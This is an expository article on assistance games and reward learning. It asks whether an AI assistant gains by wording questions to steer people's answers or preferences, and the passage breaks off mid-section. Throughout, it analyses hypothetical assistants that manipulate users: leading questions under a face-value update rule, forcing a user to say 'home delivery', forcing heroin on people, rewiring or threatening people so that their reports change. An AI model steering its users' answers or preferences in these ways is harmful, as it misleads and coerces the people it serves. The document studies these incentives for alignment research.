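# Information-gathering questions in assistance games and the incentive to influence the answers

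## How does an assistance-game agent decide what to ask?

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI assistant work towards a shared goal that only the person knows. The assistant receives the same reward as the person, so it does well only by finding out what the person wants and acting on it. One way to find out is to ask. A travel assistant can ask whether its user likes the coast, and a household robot can hold up two plates and wait for someone to point. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form, and many papers still call the model by that title or its abbreviation, CIRL.

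The usual theory assumes that a question measures a person's preference, with some error, and leaves that preference unchanged. In practice, wording can change an answer, and asking about something can change how much a person wants it. A program that picks questions by how much they raise its own score could therefore come to favour questions that push the person towards an answer, or a preference, that makes a high score easier to get. Whether it does depends on what the program maximises and how it learns from replies.

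### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by a list of ingredients:

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states, and both players can see the current one. A^H and A^R are the sets of actions open to the human and the robot, here the person and the assistant. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of things the person might want, and θ (theta) is the one they do want. R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward, a single number that both players receive. Both players know the prior P₀, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

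The game starts with a state and reward parameters θ drawn from the distribution P₀, and only the person sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The state then changes, but the definition assumes that θ is static, and a persuasive question could break that assumption.

The assistant cannot see θ, so it keeps a belief b(θ), which assigns a probability to each thing the person might want, and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever the person does something informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant chooses its actions using only this belief and the current state. The two-player game then reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state.

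A question is an ordinary assistant action after which the person's next move reveals something about θ. Asking uses up a turn and some of the person's patience, but it lets the assistant act on a better belief later. An assistant that maximises the shared reward will ask when this benefit outweighs the lost turn and patience, without any programmer having written "ask when unsure". *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common way of training chatbots on people's ratings, which discourages clarifying questions because it trains the model to produce a single highly rated reply.

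### A trip to the sea or the mountains

Suppose an assistant has to book a holiday for someone who wants either the sea or the mountains, and it gives each a probability of 1/2. A sea trip is worth 10 if the person wants the sea, a mountain trip is worth 6 if they want the mountains, and the wrong trip is worth 0.

If the assistant asks nothing, booking the sea has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and booking the mountains has an expected value of 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the assistant books the sea.

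Now suppose the assistant asks a neutral question, "Sea or mountains?", and the person answers truthfully 80% of the time, whichever they want. The assistant hears "sea" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and "mountains" equally often. The probability that the person wants the sea is (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.8 after "sea" and 0.2 after "mountains".

| Answer | Chance of hearing it | Chance the person wants the sea | Payoff from booking the sea | Payoff from booking the mountains |
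|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sea" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 |
| "Mountains" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 |

The assistant follows the answer in both cases, so its expected value is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 6.4. The question is worth 6.4 − 5 = 1.4.

All of that 1.4 comes from the second row. The answer "sea" doesn't change what the assistant books, but "mountains" makes it switch, which raises the expected value from 2 to 4.8. It gets that answer half the time, so the average gain is half of 2.8, or 1.4.

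### The value of information

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the same sum in general form for assistants built on large language models. Let U(θ, a) be the payoff of action a to someone who wants θ. The value of acting now, on belief b, is the best expected payoff available:

V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

After question q and answer y, the belief becomes b_y. The assistant does not know in advance which answer it will get, so it averages over them:

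V_post(b, q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y)

The value of information is the difference:

VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)

In the holiday example, V(b) is 5 and V_post is 6.4, so asking the question is worth 1.4. A perfectly reliable answer would be worth 3, because the assistant would then earn 10 or 6 with equal chances, an average of 8. Dong and colleagues subtract an amount c for the person's time and effort, and their assistant asks the question with the highest net value, or stops asking if none is above zero. The holiday question is therefore worth asking if c is 1 but not if c is 2.

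On this measure, a question is worth nothing if its answer cannot change what the assistant does next. If the person answered truthfully only 60% of the time, then after "mountains" the mountain trip would have an expected value of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 and the sea trip 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the assistant would book the sea trip anyway. The answer would change the booking only if the person were truthful more than 62.5% of the time. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about service software, arguing that an answer cannot have positive information value unless it changes the belief, what the software has authority to do, or the value of its later actions.

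Can a question have negative value, before any cost? Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give the standard proof that it cannot. Averaged over the possible answers, the updated beliefs come back to the belief the assistant started with. For any one fixed action, the expected payoff is a linear function of the belief, so the average over answers equals the payoff of that action now. Choosing the best action separately after each answer can only do as well or better. Put less formally, the assistant can always ignore what it hears. (Their own equations use "VoI" for the first term alone, V_post, and do the subtraction when they compare asking with acting.)

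Nguyen-Hien and colleagues state that the proof covers only questions that change information and leave the available actions and the value of each action unchanged.

### Information gain

Many systems choose questions by a different measure, which ignores payoffs altogether. Information gain is the expected fall in the assistant's uncertainty about θ. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, write it as

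I(θ; Y) = H(θ) − H(θ | Y)

where Y is the answer and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a belief is. For two possible wishes with probabilities p and 1 − p, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), in bits. The holiday assistant starts at exactly 1 bit. After either answer its belief is 80/20, which has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, so the question gains about 0.28 bits.

That calculation uses neither the 10 nor the 6. If the person answers truthfully 60% of the time, the question still gains about 0.03 bits, but its value of information is zero because the answer would never change the booking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that their method reduces to information gain if one sets costs to zero, assumes that acting teaches the assistant nothing, and replaces the task reward with the logarithm of the probability the belief gives to θ, which rewards the assistant for certainty itself.

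In active reward learning, a system learns a person's reward function by choosing comparisons to show them, usually based on information gain. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses information gain to choose which sets of candidate reward functions to show a designer. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) maximises the same quantity, which it calls mutual information, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends the approach to rewards represented by neural networks. Value of information is less common in this field, but *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) uses it, scoring a comparison by the expected change in the value of the robot's current situation. The two terms are not always kept separate. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023)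 offers information gain as one way to estimate "value of information".

The choice of measure affects how many questions the assistant asks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built two versions of the same assistant, one for each measure, and gave them ambiguous questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, the value-of-information version reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, with 5.6 clarifying questions per conversation. The information-gain version asked as many as 9 and stayed below 0.54. The scores are nearly the same, but the second version asked many more questions because it went on reducing uncertainty after the answer had stopped improving. The "user" in these tests was another language model whose instructions contained the true meaning, so no question could change what it wanted. The experiment therefore compares the two measures under the conditions where the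 standard proof holds.

### The response model

Both measures depend on a model of how people answer. This response model, p(y | q, θ), is the probability that someone who wants θ gives answer y to question q. The 80% in the holiday example is one such probability. The calculation uses the model both to predict which answers the assistant will hear and to interpret the one it does hear through Bayes' rule, which makes the new belief b_y(θ) proportional to p(y | q, θ) b(θ).

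Researchers model people's responses in different ways. Pallone and colleagues assume that θ and the options on offer fully determine a person's true choice, but that random noise sometimes changes the choice they report. The noise may depend on the true choice, but not on earlier answers or anything else about θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow a "Boltzmann-rational" person, who picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to them and β sets how reliably they pick the best one. Dong and colleagues ask a language model to predict what a user with each possible goal would reply.

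People may also choose actions that help the agent understand them, and the response model then has to account for this. In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, choosing between staples and paperclips, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone with a very slight preference for staples would make two staples if working alone. In the optimal pair of strategies, they make one of each, giving up a little immediate reward so that the robot learns how weak the preference is.

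A robot with the wrong response model can badly misread such signals. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot stacking blocks into one of two shapes. Placing the next block to the side is the only sensible move for the first shape and one of two sensible moves for the second. If the robot assumes that the person acts as though working alone, and initially assigns probability b to the first shape, a sideways move can raise that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b is below one third, the probability stays below one half, and the robot builds the second shape whatever the person does. This limit does not apply to a robot that expects the person to pick moves that tell the shapes apart. The first robot fully shares the person's goal and fails only because it misunderstands what the person's actions mean.

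### Where the framework stands

Exact solutions remain hard to compute because the assistant has to plan over every belief it might hold. Malik and colleagues reduced the computation by an exponential factor and solved cooking problems in which a robot must work out whether the person wants a sandwich or tomato soup. Lazarski and Fisac still describe optimal play as intractable in general, but they introduce a special class of games in which one informative move is enough to identify the goal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the idea in ordinary language by planning only one question ahead, which they acknowledge is short-sighted.

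In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first provably efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant who learn to play these games over many rounds. The pair's average reward approaches at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The person's preferences may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. If preferences can respond to what has happened in the game, they prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover persuasive questions, because a preference that changes in response to a question depends on what happened in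 the game.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one at all. An assistance game's uncertainty about θ represents only the first kind of doubt. If someone has no settled preference between the sea and the mountains until the assistant asks, the question may have nothing to measure, and asking it could help produce the preference the person then reports.

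### What else a question can change

A neutral question changes only what the assistant knows. An influencing question also has other effects, which can enter the formula for the value of information in three places.

The way an agent words a question can change the answer, which alters p(y | q, θ), the probability of answer y given question q and preferences θ. "You'd love a week by the sea, wouldn't you?" will probably get more people to say "sea", including some who want the mountains. Conversational style may have an effect even without a leading phrase, and *Should We Tailor the Talk?* (2025) studies how a recommender's style, as opposed to the content of its questions, affects what users tell it. Making a question easier to answer also changes p(y | q, θ), but it isn't influence in this sense, because it makes the answer depend more on θ rather than on the wording. *Learning Reward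 Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) prefers information gain to an older selection rule partly because information gain accounts for how confidently a person can answer.

A question can also change θ. A photograph of an empty beach may make a person who wanted the mountains want the sea instead, and the answer "sea" is then truthful. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), in which the assistant's action helps determine both the next θ and the next state of the world. Their θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates outcomes, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

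Finally, a question can change what the person believes or does next without changing their underlying wish. Someone who is asked three questions about beach hotels may conclude that mountain trips are unavailable, or may turn down a friend's invitation to go hiking. The mountain trip can then be worth less than 6 by the time the assistant books, so U(θ, a) has changed. The proof that information never hurts does not cover changes to θ or to the person's plans.

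From the assistant's side these cases can look identical, because all it records is the word "sea".

### Incentive and side effect

An agent has an incentive to influence someone when doing so raises its score on its own objective. Nothing described so far gives the assistant such an incentive. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) states a two-part test: the agent must be able to cause the event, and the event must raise the reward the agent expects to observe.

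In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues make this precise with causal diagrams. In their main example, a recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. To isolate the role of opinion, they ask how many clicks a given post would get if the user held the opinion that a different post would have produced. If that change in opinion can change the number of clicks, the recommender may have an "instrumental control incentive" over opinion. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), describes how to remove this incentive by rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks, using a prediction that leaves out any change in opinion. The posts may still change users' opinions, but doing so no longer increases the recommender's reward.

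Everitt and colleagues define the value of information only for variables that the decision does not affect. The answer to a holiday question meets this requirement for the later booking, which cannot change the answer, but not for the choice of question, which can change it. An assistant choosing between questions therefore has partial control over the answer, and the usual formula is safe to use only if the model correctly includes the effects of asking.

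An assistant can do harm by influencing people even if it has no incentive to influence them. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that an assistant's recommendations could change people's preferences for the worse even if its rewards matched their true interests. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentive, intent, covertness and harm separately, and notes that a model can learn manipulative language just by imitating its training data. Carroll and colleagues use "influence incentive" more broadly, to include accidental side effects.

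The beach photograph illustrates the narrower meaning. Suppose the assistant shows it because people answer more clearly when they have a picture to look at, but it also turns some mountain-lovers into sea-lovers. If the assistant's score depends on what the person wanted before seeing the picture, changing that preference doesn't raise the score and is a side effect. If the score depends on what the person wants on arrival, each such change replaces a preference worth at most 6 with one worth up to 10, so the assistant has a reason to show the picture even to someone whose answer it already knows.

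## Does an agent that updates correctly gain anything by steering the answer?

In the holiday example, the assistant's expected payoff is 8 after the answer "sea" and 4.8 after "mountains". This difference gives the assistant no reason to word the question so that more people say "sea", provided that the person already has a settled preference and the assistant knows how its wording affects replies. The expected payoff after "sea" is 8 only because people who want the mountains seldom say it, and it falls if the wording gets them to say it more often.

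### The expected belief stays where it was

To predict how likely each answer y to question q is, the assistant averages its response model over its current belief b(θ):

p(y | q) = Σ_θ p(y | q, θ) b(θ)

By Bayes' rule, its belief after hearing y is:

b_y(θ) = p(y | q, θ) b(θ) / p(y | q)

To find the belief the assistant expects to end up with, multiply each new belief by the chance of the answer that leads to it, and add up the results:

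Σ_y p(y | q) b_y(θ) = Σ_y p(y | q, θ) b(θ) = b(θ)

The last step holds because the probabilities of the possible answers sum to 1. This result, known as conservation of expected evidence, applies to every question, however loaded. It rests on two assumptions. The term p(y | q) cancels only if the assistant predicts answers with the same model it uses to interpret them, and b(θ) is the same for every question only if θ does not depend on what the assistant asks.

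Now suppose the assistant asks, "You'd love a week by the sea, wouldn't you?", and 95% of people say "sea" whatever they want. After "sea", the probability that the person wants the sea is (0.5 × 0.95) / 0.95 = 0.5. After "mountains", it is (0.5 × 0.05) / 0.05 = 0.5. The assistant books the sea either way and expects a payoff of 5, the same as if it hadn't asked. The leading question therefore has a value of 0, compared with 1.4 for the neutral one.

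The same argument applies to an agent that is certain what answer it will get. *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that does not know whether it should make cakes or cause deaths, but knows that a human would answer "cake". If its expected belief is the same whether or not it asks, it must already value cake, so it gains nothing by arranging the conversation.

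The post then describes a case that seems to be an exception to this argument. The agent gets one attempt at either of two tasks. One always succeeds and the other succeeds 10% of the time, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With no further information, it expects 0.275. Then someone it trusts remarks that the right task is the hard one, and now it can't expect more than 0.1 whatever else it learns. The post concludes that the agent would rather have silenced the speaker. Commenters objected that a Bayesian agent would not, and they are right. Before the remark, the agent considers it equally likely to hear that the right task is the easy one. It would expect 0.05 after hearing "hard" and 0.5 after hearing "easy", which average to the same 0.275 it expects with no remark, so it gains nothing by silencing the speaker.

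The proof that free information never hurts assumes that asking a question does not alter the outcome, and that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates a failure of the first assumption with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, but lights it early to make sure it works, so it is spent when it is needed. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds the case of a reader who learns the villain's name before choosing a crime novel, and so loses the pleasure of reading it. A correct updater can have good reason to avoid questions like these because of what asking does to the outcome.

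### Why a less revealing answer is worth no more

Conservation of expected belief is a weak safeguard by itself. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* points out that an agent would also conserve its expected belief if it built a robot that rewired people to answer at random. We have to compare how much different questions reveal to see why an agent that updates correctly would not build such a robot.

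Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) gives a way to compare two questions. Question B is a garbling of question A if someone could turn the answers to A into answers with the same statistics as those to B, using nothing but random numbers. Anyone who has the answer to A can then do at least as well as someone who has the answer to B, because they can convert it and follow whatever plan they would have used with B. Blackwell proved this for any number of possible states. For two states, as in the holiday example, he also proved the converse: if A is at least as useful as B for every decision, then B is a garbling of A. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the later, general version, and shows that a garbling can only pull beliefs back towards where they started.

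The 95% question is an extreme garbling of the neutral one, equivalent to discarding the person's neutral answer and recording "sea" 95 times in 100. A milder push could turn half of all "mountains" answers into "sea". Then 90% of sea-lovers and 60% of mountain-lovers say "sea". The assistant hears "sea" three times in four, and the chance that the person wants the sea is then only 0.6. Its expected payoff is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4.8 = 5.7, so the question is worth 0.7, half as much as the neutral version, even though the answer that leads to the better payoff is now more common.

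Random rewiring makes answers independent of θ, so it too is worth nothing. But *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* gives a nastier example, in which a robot works out how each person is about to answer and then rewires them to say the opposite. Blackwell's argument doesn't protect against this, because reversed answers reveal exactly as much as the originals. The assistant can read "sea" as "mountains", so the question would still be worth 1.4. The objection to the rewiring is that it harms the person, and the assistant will take that harm into account only if it is part of the shared reward.

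### When a slanted question is the best one

Some slanted questions are not garblings of the neutral one, and they can be worth more. Suppose 60% of people think about the question and answer truthfully, while the other 40% reply carelessly. If the wording is neutral, careless people are equally likely to say "sea" or "mountains", so 80% of all answers are truthful, as in the original example. If the wording leans towards either answer, all the careless people give that answer.

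| Wording | Chance of "sea" | Chance the person wants the sea after "sea" | Chance the person wants the mountains after "mountains" | Expected payoff | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Leans towards the sea | 0.7 | 0.71 | 1 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Leans towards the mountains | 0.3 | 1 | 0.71 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

The best question is biased towards the sea, which the assistant would have booked anyway. Anyone who still says "mountains" must prefer them, so the assistant never switches to the mountains by mistake. In political science, Myers (1998) makes the same point about advisers in *When biased advice is a good thing*, which argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

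The best direction of slant depends on what the agent already believes and how reliable the sources are. Montanari and Nunnari (2019) model sources that tell the truth when they know it and otherwise report their favourite answer, much like the careless travellers. If the sources are equally reliable, a Bayesian does better with the one that leans towards what it already believes. The opposite source is better only if it is sufficiently more reliable. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) studied such choices in a laboratory experiment, reported in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, and found that people often picked the worse source, most commonly because they looked for confirmation.

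The assistant gains here from influencing what careless people say, so it literally has an incentive to influence the answer. But it has no incentive to make itself or anyone else conclude that the person wants the sea. Its expected belief that they do is still 0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.5. If a different wording led careless people to say nothing, the assistant would still book the sea for them and expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8, the same as with the slanted question. The gain comes from keeping careless people from answering "mountains", whether they say "sea" or nothing instead.

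### The argument between Armstrong and Christiano

Two AI safety researchers argued over whether assistance games have this protection. Stuart Armstrong (2016) claimed in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that they do not. He wrote that an agent whose goal depends on what it learns has an incentive to manipulate the learning. If it models people as perfectly rational and can predict and manipulate them, it can force someone to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. He thought that giving it a variety of models of human error would not help, because it would also manipulate its choice among those.

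Paul Christiano replied in the comments, asking whether Armstrong had ever seen an implementation that would do this. In the usual Bayesian design, a person's preferences exist before the agent acts, and what the person says is evidence of them. Conservation then holds for any sequence of actions. Christiano wrote that he "literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior" unless the designer either writes the update rule in directly, for instance by having the agent accept whatever people say about their preferences, or specifies a model in which the agent's actions affect those preferences.

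They tested the claim on a delivery robot, an example set out in full on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its user wants a parcel delivered to their home and a 40% chance that they want it at the office. Delivering to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. On the way to the home, the robot will pass the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user can correct it. A naive robot maximises the most likely reward function, which values home delivery at 1 and office delivery at 0. If the user sees the robot, there is a 40% chance they will send it to the office, so it would give up as much as 0.4 in reward to take a detour that avoids them. A robot that treats the right destination as an unknown fact would give up as much as 0.4 to pass the restaurant, because the user can correct it there, which raises its chance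 of success from 0.6 to 1.

Armstrong answered that it depends on how the designer defines the unknown fact. Suppose the home counts as the right place if "the human says home delivery, if asked", and the office trip uses more energy, which lowers the reward by 0.2. The robot will then force the user to say "home delivery", because a forced answer earns it 1 and a free answer earns it an expected 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. If the right place is instead the one the user already wanted, a forced answer reveals nothing. The robot can then do no better than take the parcel home for an expected 0.6, so it prefers the free answer, which is still worth 0.92.

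Christiano called the first definition a very strange thing to write down. His logic is right, since a robot that defines what is correct by the words spoken falls under the exceptions he had already named. Armstrong's stronger point was about practice. He thought most proposals for learning people's values break the condition, and said he had not seen a decent Bayesian one. Christiano agreed in part, saying that a model of how observations relate to preferences is very difficult to specify. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) draws much the same boundary. It describes a process the agent cannot influence as akin to Bayesian updating, and calls a process "riggable" if the agent can push it towards a reward it prefers.

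Armstrong's other example doesn't depend on an odd definition. Someone threatens a person with a gun and tells them to report that they are maximally happy. An agent with a sensible model of people would conclude that the person is lying, but an agent that models people as always rational would conclude that the person really likes being threatened in this way. Armstrong granted that the second agent cannot influence people's reports according to its own model, but said its behaviour would look like influence to anyone else.

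If such an agent could predict the report, then by conservation of expected evidence it would already believe that people enjoy being threatened, before it had threatened anyone. It would threaten them because of that belief, even if they were gagged and could report nothing. So it has no incentive to obtain the report, and Christiano's claim holds, but the agent still threatens people at gunpoint.

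Armstrong later described the problem more formally in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*. Suppose a person will pursue one goal if the robot manipulates them and another if it does not. The robot can treat this as a single fixed preference θ, "the first goal if manipulated, the second otherwise". In theory, it then only learns about θ and never changes it. In practice, it decides whether to manipulate the person based on which goal it expects to find easier. Conservation still holds, but for a θ that is not what the person wants.

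### One wrong model, or two that disagree

Christiano also claimed that an inaccurate model does not create an incentive to influence the answers. If the agent fails to see that its actions affect what people say, it has no reason to choose actions for that effect. If it does see this, it will discount what they say.

The holiday example supports his claim, within limits. Suppose the assistant wrongly believes that people answer the leading 95% question truthfully 80% of the time, just like the neutral one. It expects 6.4 from either question, so it has no reason to prefer the leading one unless that question is slightly quicker to ask. If it is, the assistant will ask it, believe the answers, and book the sea 95% of the time and the mountains 5% of the time, regardless of what people want. It then earns 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 3 = 4.9, which is 1.5 less than it would have earned with the neutral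 question and slightly less than it would have earned by asking nothing.

The mistake can also make the assistant favour the leading question. If it believed that 90% of people answered that question truthfully, it would expect 7.2 and ask it every time. It would be seeking information that the answers don't provide, and would be just as willing to ask a question that pushed people towards the mountains. An outside observer could not tell from the questions alone why the assistant keeps asking leading ones.

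Experience might correct the error. If people answered truthfully 80% of the time, at most 80% of them could say "sea", even if everyone wanted the sea, so a run of answers in which 95% said "sea" would show that the model was wrong. The assistant can learn this only if it has an alternative model. Jessica Taylor, another participant in the 2016 exchange, pointed out that no amount of data may be enough to identify the right combination of preferences and irrationality, because people who like apples behave the same way as people who irrationally act as if they do.

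An agent with a wrong model can do lasting damage without trying to steer the answer. *CIRL wireheading* describes an agent that can move between two states or let its human supervisor decide. In one state, the agent's observations are corrupted. When the supervisor tries to leave that state, the agent misreads the action as a choice to stay, concludes that the supervisor likes it there, and always stays from then on. The agent wants to do what the supervisor prefers but is mistaken about what that is.

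The incentive does appear if an agent has two models that disagree. In Taylor's example, an agent assigns a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, which is worth 5 to them if they do and −5 if they don't. The agent assumes that people report their liking correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have been given the drug. Giving heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and yields no extra information, so the agent does not give it. Taylor then described a different agent, which uses an accurate model to predict what people will say and an inaccurate one to infer what they want. Suppose the accurate model predicts that anyone given heroin will say they like it. Under the inaccurate model, that reply is 80% reliable, so it raises the chance that they like it from 40% to about 73%. The agent therefore calculates an expected value of about +2.3 for giving heroin.

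The same split makes the holiday assistant prefer the leading question. It correctly predicts that 95% of people will say "sea", but interprets each answer as though the question had been neutral.

| The assistant's models | Expected payoff, neutral question | Expected payoff, leading question | What the leading question really earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accurate model | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| One wrong model, which treats the leading question as neutral | 6.4 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
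| Accurate predictions, wrong interpretation | 6.4 | 7.84 | 4.9 |

In the last row, the assistant multiplies the payoff of 8 it assigns to "sea" by 0.95 and the payoff of 4.8 it assigns to "mountains" by 0.05. The choice of question alone raises its expected belief that the person wants the sea from 0.5 to 0.77, which violates conservation of expected evidence.

Armstrong said this was not the agent he had in mind. He replied that his two models do not contradict each other, because a person can count as perfectly rational if they like heroin only when someone forces it on them. This is the gun example again, in which the agent is wrong about what people want and gains nothing from their reports. Taylor did not know of anyone who had advocated the two-model design, and Christiano thought it was unusual and would need some justification.

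Developers could still accidentally build an agent that gains by steering the answer. An assistance-game solver may interpret people's moves on the assumption that they play the best available strategy, while a language model trained on real conversations predicts what they will say. A developer who combines the two gets an agent that predicts answers accurately but misinterprets them. Poor record-keeping can have a similar effect. An assistant might save "prefers the sea" to a user's profile but not the leading question that produced the answer. If its score is its own later estimate of how well the booking suits the user, it can raise that score by asking the leading question. Schwarz (2025) argues more generally in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that an agent that drops beliefs its earlier evidence supported could manipulate its evidence to become more confident of whatever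 it would like to be true.

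## Which ways of learning from answers reward steering?

An assistant that follows the face-value rule assumes that people want whatever they say they want, regardless of how it got them to say it. This is the simplest way to learn from an answer, but it gives the assistant a reason to ask leading questions if it can predict how people react to its wording.

### The face-value rule in the holiday example

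After "sea", the face-value assistant is certain that the person wants the sea, so it books the sea trip and expects 10. After "mountains", it books the mountain trip and expects 6. The neutral question gets each answer half the time, so the assistant expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The leading question gets "sea" 95% of the time, so the assistant expects 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8. It therefore asks the leading question.

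The leading question leaves the person worse off, because the assistant books whichever trip they name. As in the earlier examples, they get an average of 4.9 from it, compared with 6.4 from the neutral question.

| What the assistant does | Score the assistant expects | What the person gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing and books the sea | 5 | 5 |
| Has the person toss a coin and read out "sea" or "mountains" | 8 | 4 |
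| Asks the neutral question | 8 | 6.4 |
| Asks the leading question | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Forces the person to say "sea" | 10 | 5 |

If p is the chance of hearing "sea", the assistant's expected score is 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p. What people want affects this score only by affecting what they say. Suppose that only 20% of people want the sea. The leading question still scores 9.8, against 7.28 for the neutral one, but the person can expect to get only 2.14 from the leading question, compared with 5.44 from the neutral one.

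*Rigged reward learning* separates the incentive to learn from the incentive to bias in a case like this. The leading question scores 4.8 more than asking nothing: 3 from becoming certain, which is the value of a perfectly reliable answer, and 1.8 from hearing "sea" more often. The post also points out that an agent that can't easily learn may randomise its reward function instead, as the coin toss does. If both trips were worth 10, the assistant would have no reason to prefer either answer, but it would still rate a coin toss as highly as a considered reply.

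### Why the rule rewards steering

The face-value assistant is an extreme case of the agent with two inconsistent models. It correctly predicts the effect of its wording, but when it hears "sea", it learns as though everyone who says it means it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a similar diagnosis in the Alignment Newsletter in 2020. Suppose Alice prefers apples to bananas, and a robot infers that she likes whichever fruit she eats. Apples are rigid and easier for the robot to grasp, so it can earn more reward if Alice likes apples. It learns to throw away the bananas, watches her eat an apple, and then gives her more apples. The robot would have done the same if she had preferred bananas. According to Shah, this happens because the designers train the part of the system that acts but not the part that updates, so the first part learns to "trick" the second. An assistance game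 avoids this by rewarding the whole policy according to the prior over what the person wants, although Shah added that a bad prior or update rule can still cause harm.

Armstrong doubted that one part of an agent would lack information that another part had. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, he returned to the heroin example and argued that both parts might settle on a reward function that favours forcing the drug on people, without either part deceiving the other. Shah replied that this was a real problem, but that it came from the prior and not from rigged learning. The two problems need different remedies. A designer can fix the face-value assistant by making it interpret answers with the same model it uses to predict them, but that would not help an agent whose single model of people is wrong.

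Armstrong also gave an example in which the model might be right. A patient may want an operation only if they consent to it. An AI that knows the operation would help then has a reason to persuade them, because their consent is part of what makes the operation good, as well as evidence that it is. The difficulty is deciding which kinds of persuasion leave the consent genuine.

Choosing questions by their value of information doesn't prevent steering if the assistant takes answers at face value. A commenter on Armstrong's *Reward function learning* (2018) proposed asking people to label the cases with the highest value of information. Armstrong objected that an AI might then look for a series of questions that ended with the person apparently agreeing to a lobotomy. The commenter answered that asking has little value if the AI already knows what the person will say. Armstrong replied that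 this fails if the designer has programmed an answer to count as an endorsement "rather than as a genuine need for information". Both points hold in the holiday example. The leading question has zero value for an assistant that updates correctly, but the face-value assistant applies the same formula and gets 9.8 − 5 = 4.8.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

It can be hard to tell from a description whether a learning rule has this flaw. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that starts with a 50-50 prior on "cake" and "death" and updates on what its programmer says. He calls this rule "entirely riggable" because the agent can influence what the programmer says, even though the rule sounds like ordinary Bayesian learning.

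Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg give a general test in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They consider an agent that learns its reward function and pursues it at the same time. A history h is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process, which they call ρ (rho), assigns a probability to each possible reward function R once the history is complete:

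P(R | h, ρ)

This definition is deliberately broad. It covers Bayesian updating, the face-value rule, and even an agent that writes down its own reward function and then obeys it.

The agent picks a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, to maximise its expected score under whichever reward function it ends up with:

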